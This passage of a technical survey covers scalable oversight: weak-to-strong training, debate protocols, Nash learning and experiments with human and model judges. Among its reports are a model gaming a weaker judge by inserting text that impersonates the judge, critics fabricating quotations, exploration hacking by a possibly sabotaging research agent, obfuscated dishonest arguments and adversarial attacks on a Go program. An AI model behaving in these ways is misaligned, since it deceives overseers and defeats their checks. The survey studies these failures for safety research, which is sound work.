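The misfit is largest at the first stopping time, when the student is much worse than its teacher. By the last stopping time, the student almost reproduces the teacher's predictions.

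Medvedev and colleagues prove that a well-stopped ReLU student can beat its teacher by an arbitrarily large factor as the teacher grows, if the truth is a suitable polynomial. They also prove a limit. If errors are measured as a share of the target's mean square, and L is the error of an optimally trained teacher, the student's error is at least

(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))²/4,

whatever the stopping time. For a teacher error of 0.1 this is about 0.009, for 0.5 it is 0.19, and for 0.9 it is 0.65. A teacher that has learned almost nothing therefore cannot produce a good student in this model. A chain of students, each teaching the next, faces a similar limit. The proof covers only random-feature networks and some close relatives, and Medvedev and colleagues leave open whether deep networks face one too.

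Another family of theories, which Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan began in 2024, relies on the structure of the data. The student can learn only functions that are robust to a few wrong labels among many correctly labelled neighbours. For example, a teacher might correctly label eight of ten paraphrases of a question. A student that must give all ten the same answer matches more labels by answering correctly, so it corrects the teacher's two errors. If the teacher gets six wrong, the same constraint makes the student wrong on all ten. These theories replace convexity with an assumption about neighbouring examples, and that assumption can fail where the teacher's errors cluster.

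The student learns no new features in either account. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse a student that does learn them. The teacher is a linear network, and the student has a trained layer of ReLU units followed by a fixed output layer. Each input contains easy features, hard features or both, plus noise. A hard feature can appear with either sign for the same label, so the linear teacher cannot use it, but the ReLU student can use separate units for the two signs.

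The teacher guesses at random on inputs that have only hard features, but it correctly labels inputs that have both easy and hard features by using the easy ones. The student can learn the hard features from those correct labels. The student's class contains a perfect classifier, so the problem is realizable, but the class is not convex, and the loss is not convex in the weights. The proof analyzes gradient descent directly instead of assuming that it finds the minimum.

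Oh and colleagues tested this with 30% hard-only inputs. The teacher should get half of these wrong, for an accuracy of 85%, and its measured accuracy was 85.1%. The student's result depended on the amount of data:

- With 75 examples, the student fitted all the teacher's labels by memorizing noise, and was about as accurate as the teacher on new data.
- With 2,000 examples, it again fitted the teacher's labels but became more accurate than the teacher on new data.
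- With 20,000 examples, it was nearly perfect on new data early in training, while still disagreeing with about 15% of the labels. Further training made it fit more of the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new data fell.

In the last case, the early gain was about 15 percentage points, the same as the disagreement, because the student disagreed with the teacher almost only where the teacher was wrong. With 2,000 examples, the student improved even though it matched all its training labels, so the misfit has to be measured on new inputs.

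The predicted pattern appeared in these experiments even though they violate some of the theorem's conditions. For example, the theorem requires the number of input dimensions to exceed the square of the number of examples used to train the teacher, but the experiment used 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 examples.

### When all the weights train

Burns and colleagues trained the representations as well as the heads in their GPT-2 and GPT-4 experiments. Charikar and colleagues point out that the gain in these experiments increased with the misfit, or disagreement, between student and teacher. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident answers lowered the agreement and improved the student. This is a weaker relationship than the equality between gain and misfit seen with linear heads.

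In Charikar and colleagues' theorem, the misfit is a lower limit on the reduction in squared error, but for accuracy, the disagreement between student and teacher is an upper limit on the gain. When they disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on 20% of questions and the student is right on three quarters of those, the student gains 15 percentage points and loses 5, for a net gain of 10.

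Oh and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network on labels from a simpler network. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones in images. They added noise to the images and dimmed some of the digits to make them hard to see. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Examples labelled by the teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
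| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The gain rises and then falls, in line with their theory, but the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Xu and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 14 billion. Their main results are test losses and accuracies, which show whether a student improves but not whether its gain matches its misfit. Students that learned from the average of several teachers had a lower loss than students that learned from one, mostly because their predictions varied less between runs. This fits the idea that a student gains by approaching its posterior mean teacher.

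The effect of student size fits this explanation less well. Larger students improved mainly through lower bias, the error of the average prediction over many runs. If every student matched its posterior mean teacher, the average student would equal the average teacher and have the same bias. The larger students must therefore have corrected errors that their teachers shared. Knowledge from pretraining could explain this, but Xu and colleagues say existing theory lacks a quantitative account of pretraining.

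Their theory also suggests training on reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of student and teacher in the loss, much as Mulgund and Pabbaraju's objective does. With all weights trained, reverse cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy in all six tests on one preference data set, HH-RLHF, but in only one of six on the other, CAI-Harmless.

The largest student was not always the best. With Qwen-1.8B as the teacher and ordinary cross-entropy, Qwen-7B reached 68.5% on HH-RLHF, while Qwen-14B reached only 66.0%. Xu and colleagues saw a similar reversal in the loss on a data set of product reviews. They suggest that a very capable student may fit its teacher too closely, which would reduce both the misfit and the gain.

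## Whether training two networks against each other reaches equilibrium

In debate, each network's best strategy depends on what the other does, so it can change during training, unlike the teacher's fixed labels in weak-to-strong training. The main theorems about debate describe what happens if both sides play optimally. Showing that training leads to optimal play requires separate arguments.

### What an honest debater can win

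Irving and colleagues illustrate their PSPACE theorem with the problem of counting the primes up to some huge number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. They repeat this on the half Bob picks until a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range of 10¹⁸ numbers this takes about 60 rounds, and if Alice tells the truth, Bob has no winning reply. But the debaters have to know the exact count in every range they discuss, and for large enough numbers no real network could compute those counts.

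Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, reduce the computation an honest debater needs. In one of their protocols, for tasks where a person could check any single step, one debater writes out all the steps, the other points to one that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs roughly the time it takes to do the task once, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

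People's judgements also vary, so in another version Alice states the probability that a person would approve each step. Errors of size 1/T could add up over T steps and change the outcome, so the theorem assumes that an error in these probabilities changes the final probability by at most K times the size of the error. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with T, and the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, although a tighter proof might need far fewer.

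These protocols need an argument that someone could write out in full. If the debaters instead split a question into subclaims and examine only some of them, a dishonest Alice can choose subclaims so hard that neither debater can find the false one, even if both know one exists. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses it by having Bob assign a probability to each subclaim. Alice must then identify a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can locate the flaw, Bob wins.

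They prove that Bob can do this with not much more computation than Alice uses, but some correct arguments also lose because their conclusions would change if the subclaims' probabilities changed slightly. The paper originally defined this stability condition in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

All three results show that good strategies exist. Irving and colleagues know of no theory that explains why self-play should settle on such strategies, and they describe how it might fail to. Two debaters could learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while.

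### When preferences go round in a circle

Nash learning from human feedback also trains two policies against each other, and the winner is the one whose responses people prefer. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the last third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward function can match these majority preferences, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A.

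Nash learning looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. Here that policy gives each response a third of the time. If a policy can be any probability distribution over responses, John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists. In practice, researchers usually also penalize each player's KL divergence from a reference policy. As in debate, this formulation defines a solution without giving a way to reach it.

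### How convexity makes average play converge

A *mixed strategy* chooses at random among fixed strategies. Mixed strategies form a convex set, and a player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities when the opponent's probabilities don't change. Given these two facts, a modest property of each player's learning is enough for convergence.

The property concerns *regret*, which here means how much more a player would have earned over T rounds by using the best single strategy throughout. Let u(x, y) be Alice's payoff, Bob's being the negative of it, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the mixed strategies they used. Then

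(Alice's regret + Bob's regret)/T = max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y).

The right side is the *exploitability* of the average strategies, the total that the two players could gain if each switched strategies while the other kept theirs. It is zero only at an equilibrium. Linearity makes the average payoff against Bob's past strategies equal to the payoff against their average, ȳ, and convexity ensures that Bob can play ȳ. So if both players' regret grows more slowly than T, their average play approaches equilibrium.

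*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how much computation it takes to approach equilibrium when the strategies are pieces of text. Good algorithms have regret of order √(T ln N) after T rounds with N strategies. For 100-word responses from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, ln N is about 1,080, so if we ignore constants, exploitability falls to 0.1 after about 110,000 rounds. That many rounds is feasible, but the work standard algorithms do in each round grows with N, which is about 10⁴⁷⁰.

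They avoid this problem by assuming an *optimization oracle*, a procedure that returns the best response to everything the opponent has done so far. An exact best response is not enough, because an efficient algorithm that relies on it can still have regret of order √N. If the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing, the player's choices become harder to predict, and one call per round brings regret back to order √(T ln N). In small experiments with debating language models, adding noise improved the outcome in some settings.

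For a network, however, finding the best response is itself a training problem that is not convex in the weights. Chen and colleagues count each call to the oracle as one unit of time, so their theorem doesn't account for how long that problem takes to solve.

### What single networks lose

The convergence result is about the average strategy, which averaging the networks' weights doesn't produce. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Alice wins if they match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose Alice's network has two weights, a and w, and shows heads with probability σ(aw). The setting (4, 2) almost always shows heads, and (2, −4) almost always shows tails. Choosing between these two networks at random each round gives heads half the time, which Bob can't exploit. Averaging their weights gives (3, −1), which shows heads only 5% of the time, so Bob wins 95% of rounds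 by always showing heads.

Alice could instead store all her past networks and pick one at random for each game. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) say in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that storing and running every past language model is prohibitive. Training one network to imitate the mixture of past networks works only if its hypothesis class contains a close approximation. Much of the theory of Nash learning therefore aims for *last-iterate* convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches equilibrium.

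An equilibrium between single networks may not exist. In matching pennies, if each network always makes the same move, one player always has a reason to switch. Allowing the networks to randomize doesn't necessarily help. Suppose Alice, who wins when the pennies match, can show heads with any probability except those between 0.4 and 0.6. Bob's best reply is always to show the side Alice shows less often. Alice's best reply is then to match him, which gives Bob a reason to switch.

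The prover-estimator theorem avoids this problem by using a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds. With finitely many strategies, such an equilibrium exists whether or not the strategies form a convex set. Committing to one move guarantees a loss in matching pennies, but it doesn't hurt an honest Alice if she has an argument that wins whatever Bob does. The order also matters for the proof, which constructs Bob by repeatedly playing a fixed Alice against herself. Training that followed the theorem closely would have to bring Bob near his best response after every change to Alice, whereas ordinary self-play changes both at once.

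### Cycling in a convex game

Gradient training can fail to settle even when convexity holds. Suppose Alice picks a number x to make xy small, and Bob picks y to make it large. The payoff is linear in each number, and the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same moment, x becomes x − 0.1y and y becomes y + 0.1x. The squared distance from equilibrium is then

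(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01·(x² + y²).

After 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, about 1.64. Other update rules do better.

| Update rule | Gradients that the players use | Distance after 100 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Those at the current position | 1.64 |
| Alternating | Alice moves first, and Bob uses her new position | About 1 |
| Extragradient | Those at the end of a trial step | 0.61 |
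| Proximal point | Those at the position where the step itself will end | 0.61 |

Alternating players circle the equilibrium indefinitely, but their average position converges, as the regret argument suggests. After 1,000 steps, the average is within about 0.02 of the equilibrium.

A penalty can also stop the outward spiral. If an added term (μ/2)(x² − y²) penalizes each player for its own distance from 0, simultaneous updates with step size 0.1 converge once μ is slightly above 0.05. A KL penalty in a preference game may therefore stabilize training as well as keep the policy near its reference.

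### A guarantee for two-layer networks

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that alternating updates reach equilibrium in some games between networks with one hidden layer. These games have hidden convexity, meaning that the payoff is convex in one network's outputs and concave in the other's, though not in their weights. Each player must also have a strongly convex penalty on its own outputs, and the term that links the players must be linear in each player's outputs. The penalty requirement excludes the game whose payoff is just xy, where alternating updates cycle without converging.

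The proof keeps both networks near their starting weights:

1. At a suitable random start, a wide network can move its outputs in every direction by changing its weights. This stays true within some distance R of the start.
2. Within that distance, both players satisfy a version of the PL condition. Alternating updates therefore converge exponentially fast, and the steps shrink so quickly that their total length is bounded.
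3. With enough hidden units, this total length is less than R, so the weights never leave the region where step 2 applies.

The required width grows as μ²n³/d, where μ measures the strength of the convexity, n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input dimensions. With 10,000 examples, 1,000 input dimensions and μ = 1, each player needs about a billion hidden units, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each unit has 1,000 input weights, so the first layer has about 10¹² weights. Changing the input dimension would not change this total, because the width falls in proportion as d rises. Doubling the number of examples multiplies the required width by eight. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that comparable theorems for training a single network need a width that grows only in proportion to n.

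The width is a sufficient condition, so much smaller networks may also converge. The theorem also assumes that an equilibrium exists. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis compare this assumption to a form of realizability, since in image generation it corresponds to a generator that can match the data exactly. They also assume a smooth activation function and describe the architecture as the main gap between their setting and practice, where networks are usually deep.

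Debate adds a further difficulty because each debater speaks several times, and the probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of its successive statements. The expected payoff is therefore linear in the probabilities of complete strategies but not in the token probabilities that a language model outputs.

### Nash learning when the policy is a network

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, study preference games with a KL penalty in which gradient descent trains the policy's weights. They point out that each player's objective is not convex in those weights, so global convergence is not guaranteed without further assumptions. They instead assume an approximate Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition and limit how abruptly the policy and its objective can change.

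In plain self-play, the policy takes gradient steps against its current self. With exact gradients, its exploitability shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor set by the error in the PL condition. For policies that share weights between prompts, that error partly reflects what the policy class cannot represent, so the floor depends on realizability.

The theorem also requires βm ≥ G², where β is the weight of the KL penalty, m is the PL constant and G bounds how fast the policy's probabilities change with its weights. It includes this condition because the best response moves whenever the policy does, and a strong penalty limits how far. Tiapkin and colleagues are not sure whether training needs this condition or only their proof does, but in their experiments with small β, exploitability sometimes rose during training.

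Their remedy is a proximal-point method, the same idea as in the last row of the table. Each outer step solves a modified game with an extra KL penalty, of weight β/η, for moving away from the previous policy. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the total penalty weight is 1.1 instead of 0.1, which makes the modified game easier to solve by self-play. The extra penalty's reference point moves with the policy, so the penalty doesn't change the final equilibrium. If the modified games are solved exactly, each outer step divides the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy by at least 1 + η/2, so halving it takes about 14 steps. The method removes the lower limit on β but still depends on the PL assumption.

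The guarantee is strongest for a policy with a separate adjustable score for every response. Zhou and colleagues had already proved that, for such policies, the last iterate converges quickly with extragradient updates, which approximate a proximal step. But Tiapkin and colleagues found that these updates were not enough to stabilize training with neural networks on a synthetic preference game. Their own method, Nash Prox, ended with the lowest exploitability.

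Nash Prox was also used to train the language model Gemma-3-4B. With a larger model as the judge, it won 53% of comparisons against online DPO and 56% against a related method called online IPO. These advantages are real but small, and the comparison included no opponent trained specifically to beat Nash Prox. The practical version also departs from the theory by replacing the previous policy with a network whose weights are a moving average of past weights. As in the matching-pennies example, averaging weights is different from averaging policies, though the difference may be small when the weights change slowly.

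### Convergence claims in a safety case

In a *safety case*, developers set out their reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Their argument needs debate training to have reached an approximate global equilibrium, and they divide this into three claims:

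- **An efficient equilibrium exists.** Some pair of models with realistic computing power plays the game almost optimally. A proof would support this, and prover-estimator debate is the protocol they have in mind.
- **Training has reached a local equilibrium.** The evidence would be that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look roughly reasonable.
- **The local equilibrium is approximately global.** No very different policy would do much better for either debater.

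The third claim has the least support. Buhl and colleagues note that a computer can quickly solve Stackelberg games whose strategies fit in a table, but they call this weak evidence because debate is not such a game. They worry that training could take far too long, for example because a model's intuitive knowledge might need an enormous tree of arguments to justify it. They also say they have no good evidence that gradient descent won't get stuck in a local minimum.

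They worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. A model that misses a strategy by accident looks much the same from outside. If Bob would produce a winning rebuttal in only one debate in a million, the rebuttal has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 100,000 debates. Rewards would then level off as they do at an equilibrium, and Alice could keep winning with a false claim.

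Buhl and colleagues want *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that neither model is missing large rewards in this way. They say they don't yet know how to get robust ones and call this a major gap. They suggest, among other things, freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob against her. If her reward drops sharply, the pair was not at equilibrium. Even an exact equilibrium would be of limited use if the judge made systematic mistakes, so the safety case has to rule those out separately.

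### Go programs that lose to strange opponents

Researchers have run essentially this test on Go programs. Go is an unusually favourable case for self-play because its rules determine the winner without error and the best programs are far stronger than any human. Irving and colleagues treat AlphaZero, which learned Go by self-play, as a debate system with the rules as judge, and cite its success as a reason to be confident in debate.

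In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues froze KataGo, a leading Go program trained by self-play, and trained other networks to beat it. These networks eventually won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though they weren't good at Go in general. The most effective attack gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, which KataGo doesn't defend until it is too late. The attack also worked against other strong programs, and a human expert could carry it out without a computer's help.

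An equilibrium player who takes each colour equally often would win at least half its games against anyone. By that measure KataGo was very far from equilibrium, even though it beat every ordinary opponent. Its millions of games against itself had rarely produced the positions where it fails.

The weakness proved hard to remove. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and switching to a different network architecture. Some of the defended programs resisted known attacks, which suggests that the networks could represent a suitable defence but that training had not produced it. Newly trained attackers still beat all three defences, mostly with new variations on the ring.

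These results show that strong play against familiar opponents is poor evidence of equilibrium. Surviving one round of attack isn't strong evidence either, since some of the defended Go programs survived one before a new attacker beat them. The results don't show that debate training will fail in the same way. An attacker in Go can steer the game into positions that neither player would normally reach, and a debater's freedom to do the same depends on the question and the protocol. Language models also start with broad knowledge from pretraining that Go programs lack.

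## Whether debaters can learn from a judge who errs

A person judging a debate sometimes picks the wrong winner, which can't happen under the rules of Go. Debaters also don't know in advance what will convince a particular judge, so they have to learn it from the verdicts. Realizability here means that the verdicts are consistent with one of the judges the debaters consider possible.

### Learning from verdicts alone

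Lechner and colleagues model debate training as a series of rounds:

1. A question arrives that has two possible answers, yes and no.
2. Alice predicts the answer.
3. Alice and Bob take turns presenting a fixed number of arguments.
4. The judge rules for yes or no, and both debaters see the verdict.

The debaters never see the correct answer. They know only a class of possible judges that includes the real one. For each possible judge, the correct answer to a question is the one for which Alice has arguments that win whatever Bob replies. A *mistake* is a round in which Alice predicts the wrong answer. Winning a round doesn't prove that she was right, because Bob may have missed a winning reply.

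Suppose the same question comes up repeatedly, and there are 20 possible arguments. Either the judge always rules no, or exactly one argument makes the judge rule yes whenever a debater uses it. If Alice and Bob cooperate, they can test two arguments per round and all 20 in ten rounds. If Alice alternates between predicting yes and no during those rounds, she makes five mistakes whichever answer is correct, and none afterwards. No deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer.

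Lechner and colleagues call this number the *debate learning dimension*, d. They define it using a tree that branches on every prediction and every set of arguments the debaters could choose, with verdicts that at least one possible judge would give. For each path through the tree, they find the highest number of mistakes under any judge consistent with the verdicts on that path. The depth of the tree is the lowest such number over all paths, and d is the greatest depth of any tree.

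If the problem is realizable, the best mistake bound for cooperating debaters who don't randomize is provably exactly d. The proof doesn't need convexity. But the optimal strategy requires considering every possible future debate, which no real network could do.

### When opposing debaters fail to learn

In ordinary debate, Alice and Bob each try to win. Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which opposing debaters make a mistake in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake in total.

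Suppose one special question has an unknown answer, which the judge always announces correctly whatever the debaters say. Alice knows that the answer to every other question is no, but she has to guess which of two arguments will survive Bob's reply. If every question is new, no strategy can stop her losing half the time on average, so any strategy that never does worse than this is optimal by a worst-case standard. Alice can therefore ignore all earlier verdicts, guess afresh each time the special question comes up, and still count as optimal.

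An Alice who remembered the verdict would be just as good by the same standard, and would make at most one mistake on the special question. So the example shows that worst-case optimal play doesn't guarantee learning, but not that opposing debaters can't learn.

How often Alice makes mistakes also depends on Bob's objective. If he minimizes his worst-case losses, all his strategies are equally good, because Alice might have an irrefutable argument every time. In one example, Alice then keeps making mistakes in a quarter of all rounds on average. If Bob instead minimizes his regret, which here counts only the losses he could have avoided, the expected total number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5.

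### Corrupted verdicts

Now suppose that k of the verdicts are wrong, meaning that the true judge in the class would have ruled the other way. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every d there is a class of judges for which any learner makes at least on the order of dk mistakes.

Suppose argument 7 of the 20 should make the judge rule yes, but the judge wrongly rules no the first 100 times a debater uses it. Debaters who allow for 100 such errors have to use every argument 101 times before they can rule out yes. That takes 1,010 rounds, and alternating predictions produce 505 mistakes. This is close to dk, which is 500 for d = 5 and k = 100, but the general theorem leaves out constants. The matching upper bound is 16dk, or 8,000 mistakes, for a randomized strategy that has to know k in advance.

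In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after every round, k false labels add only about k mistakes, because later true labels soon outweigh the false ones. The total number of mistakes is about k + √(kL) + L, ignoring constants, where L measures the complexity of the class much as d does for debate. With L = 5 and k = 100, this is about 127. But in the debate example, only one argument in 20 reveals anything, and each corrupted verdict can force the debaters to repeat the whole search.

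The lower bound concerns a specially built class and a judge who errs only on the informative verdicts, so it doesn't show that typical judges do this much damage. If the judge instead missed the convincing argument at random 10% of the time, using each argument in three rounds would leave a 0.1% chance of missing it every time, and Alice would make 15 mistakes.

But random timing is not enough for debaters to learn if all the errors favour the wrong answer. In another of their examples, the true judge rules correctly for three of the four possible pairs of arguments, and the debaters don't know which three. With this judge, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long training lasts. If the judge also rules for the wrong answer in a random third of rounds, whatever the debaters say, the verdicts are right half the time (¾ × ⅔ = ½). The verdicts then carry no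 information, and Alice is wrong in half of all rounds.

Training may make a larger share of errors harmful. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization concentrates an AI's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The honest side can lose to obfuscated arguments even with a perfect judge. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* after it arose in debates between people.

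Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She splits the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know from a fast test that x is not prime, so they know one of the ten claims is false. But they can't find out which one without factoring x, which is too hard for either of them. If Bob has to pick a range to dispute, he has only a one in ten chance of being right, and Alice can then split that range again.

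In the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob can instead give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that one of these probabilities is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing.

An honest Alice needs protection as well, because Bob could understate every probability slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a correct argument to be *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, regardless of how the errors are correlated.

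Suppose 20 of 30 studies support a drug, and Alice claims that a majority do. Her claim fails only if at least five of the 20 are wrong. If each is wrong 1% of the time, the conclusion changes most often when they fail in groups of exactly five, which happens 20 × 1% ÷ 5 = 4% of the time. So ρ is 4. A proof with 30 essential steps is much less stable. If the steps fail one at a time, each 1% of the time, the conclusion fails 30% of the time, so ρ is 30. Bob could then lower his estimate of the conclusion's probability by 30 percentage points while being only one point off on any step Alice could challenge.

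The protocol compensates by multiplying the stakes by ρ at each level, but this leaves a weak signal when ρ is large. With three levels of subclaims, an honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ⁴, or 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/810,000 for ρ = 30.

Stability replaces the assumption that an honest debater can find any flaw. Only correct arguments need to be stable, since Bob can beat false ones on average even if they aren't. An honest Alice must also be able to answer all her own subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could settle mathematical subclaims with machine-checked proofs and reserve this protocol for arguments that draw on many pieces of evidence.

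Bob's side of the proof relies on his possible probability estimates forming a convex set, in which gradient descent on a convex loss reaches estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, because each step uses the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, so a real network would have to be able to represent him, and training would have to find him by another method. The bound on his size also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per level. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims but about 10²⁷ for 30, so the drug argument would have to be split over several levels.

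The last round compares Bob's estimate with a human judgement, which the theorem assumes is correct. Irving (2025) points out in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that repeated sampling can deal with random noise in human answers, but that systematic error needs a separate robustness assumption.

### Error rates for individual checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) accounts for human error in its guarantee. Its model has one AI and no opponent. A person checks details of the AI's claim, rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it once enough checks have passed. The guarantee requires a bound on how often a check passes a false claim, and another on how often the person carries out a check wrongly.

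Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time, even allowing for human error. It then passes all of seven checks less than 1% of the time. If the AI answers adequately and the person checks correctly in 98% of rounds, a true claim passes all seven 87% of the time. With 14 checks, this falls to 75%.

These bounds can be hard to obtain. If a conference schedule violates one of its 20 requirements, checking one requirement at random misses the violation 95% of the time. Reducing the risk of missing it to 1% would take about 90 random checks, so it would be quicker to check all 20 requirements.

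Lechner and colleagues limit only the total number of errors, so all of them can fall on the most informative verdicts. Zhang and colleagues exclude this by requiring their bounds to hold in every round, whatever has been said before. An AI could break that requirement by steering the person towards questions they usually get wrong. The paper's simulations used only language models, so they don't show how often people would make such errors.

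### Debates before human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on questions about ten scientific and technological developments. They chose judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The baseline was *consultancy*, in which one copy argued for an assigned statement, true or false, and answered the judge's questions.

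Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. Because the debate group started ten points lower, it finished only about nine points ahead. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers in a confidence-weighted vote, debate raised the vote's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose by 6.9 points with debate and fell by 1.3 points with consultancy.

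Human judges also make systematic errors. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) rewrote one side's speeches in debates about detective stories, for example by adding jargon or fallacies, and had 369 people judge the debates. The rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The study used only rewrites that had swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary speeches would probably have less effect.

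Neither of the first two studies quantifies the capability gap between the debaters and their human judges. That gap matters because people sometimes know things that the AI doesn't. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed earlier successes of simple oversight methods and concluded that such knowledge probably contributed to them. This advantage will shrink as models improve.

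### Language models as judges

Carro and colleagues also used weaker models as judges, with mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. When they instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate. Using seven model judges instead of three didn't significantly improve accuracy, as one would expect if the judges tended to make the same errors. Rahman and colleagues had a better result: model judges with assigned personas reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

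In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured the capability gap directly. One copy of a strong model solved a coding or logic problem, and another copy said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether it was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the first copy defended its solution without a critic. The score in the table gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

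| Task | Debater (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Debate's gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

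The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain the results on code, where the pair with the widest gap gained nothing. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarizing them. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the share of correct ones they rejected stayed about the same, so the critic had mainly corrected the judges' bias towards agreement.

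### Training against a fixed judge

Judge errors matter more when training rewards the debaters for exploiting them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Flash Lite could solve 67% of the problems itself. In the baseline, the judge saw only a solution from the trained model, in the role of Alice. In debate, the judge also saw a critique from the same model, in the role of Bob.

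Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The difference was larger later in training, when accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob but fell without him, as Alice learned to raise her reward by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, so slower learning may explain part of this difference.

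Debate also introduced a systematic error, because the judge favoured long critiques. In early runs without a word limit, Bob won on almost every problem by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain subtle errors.

When the judge was deliberately weakened, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge.

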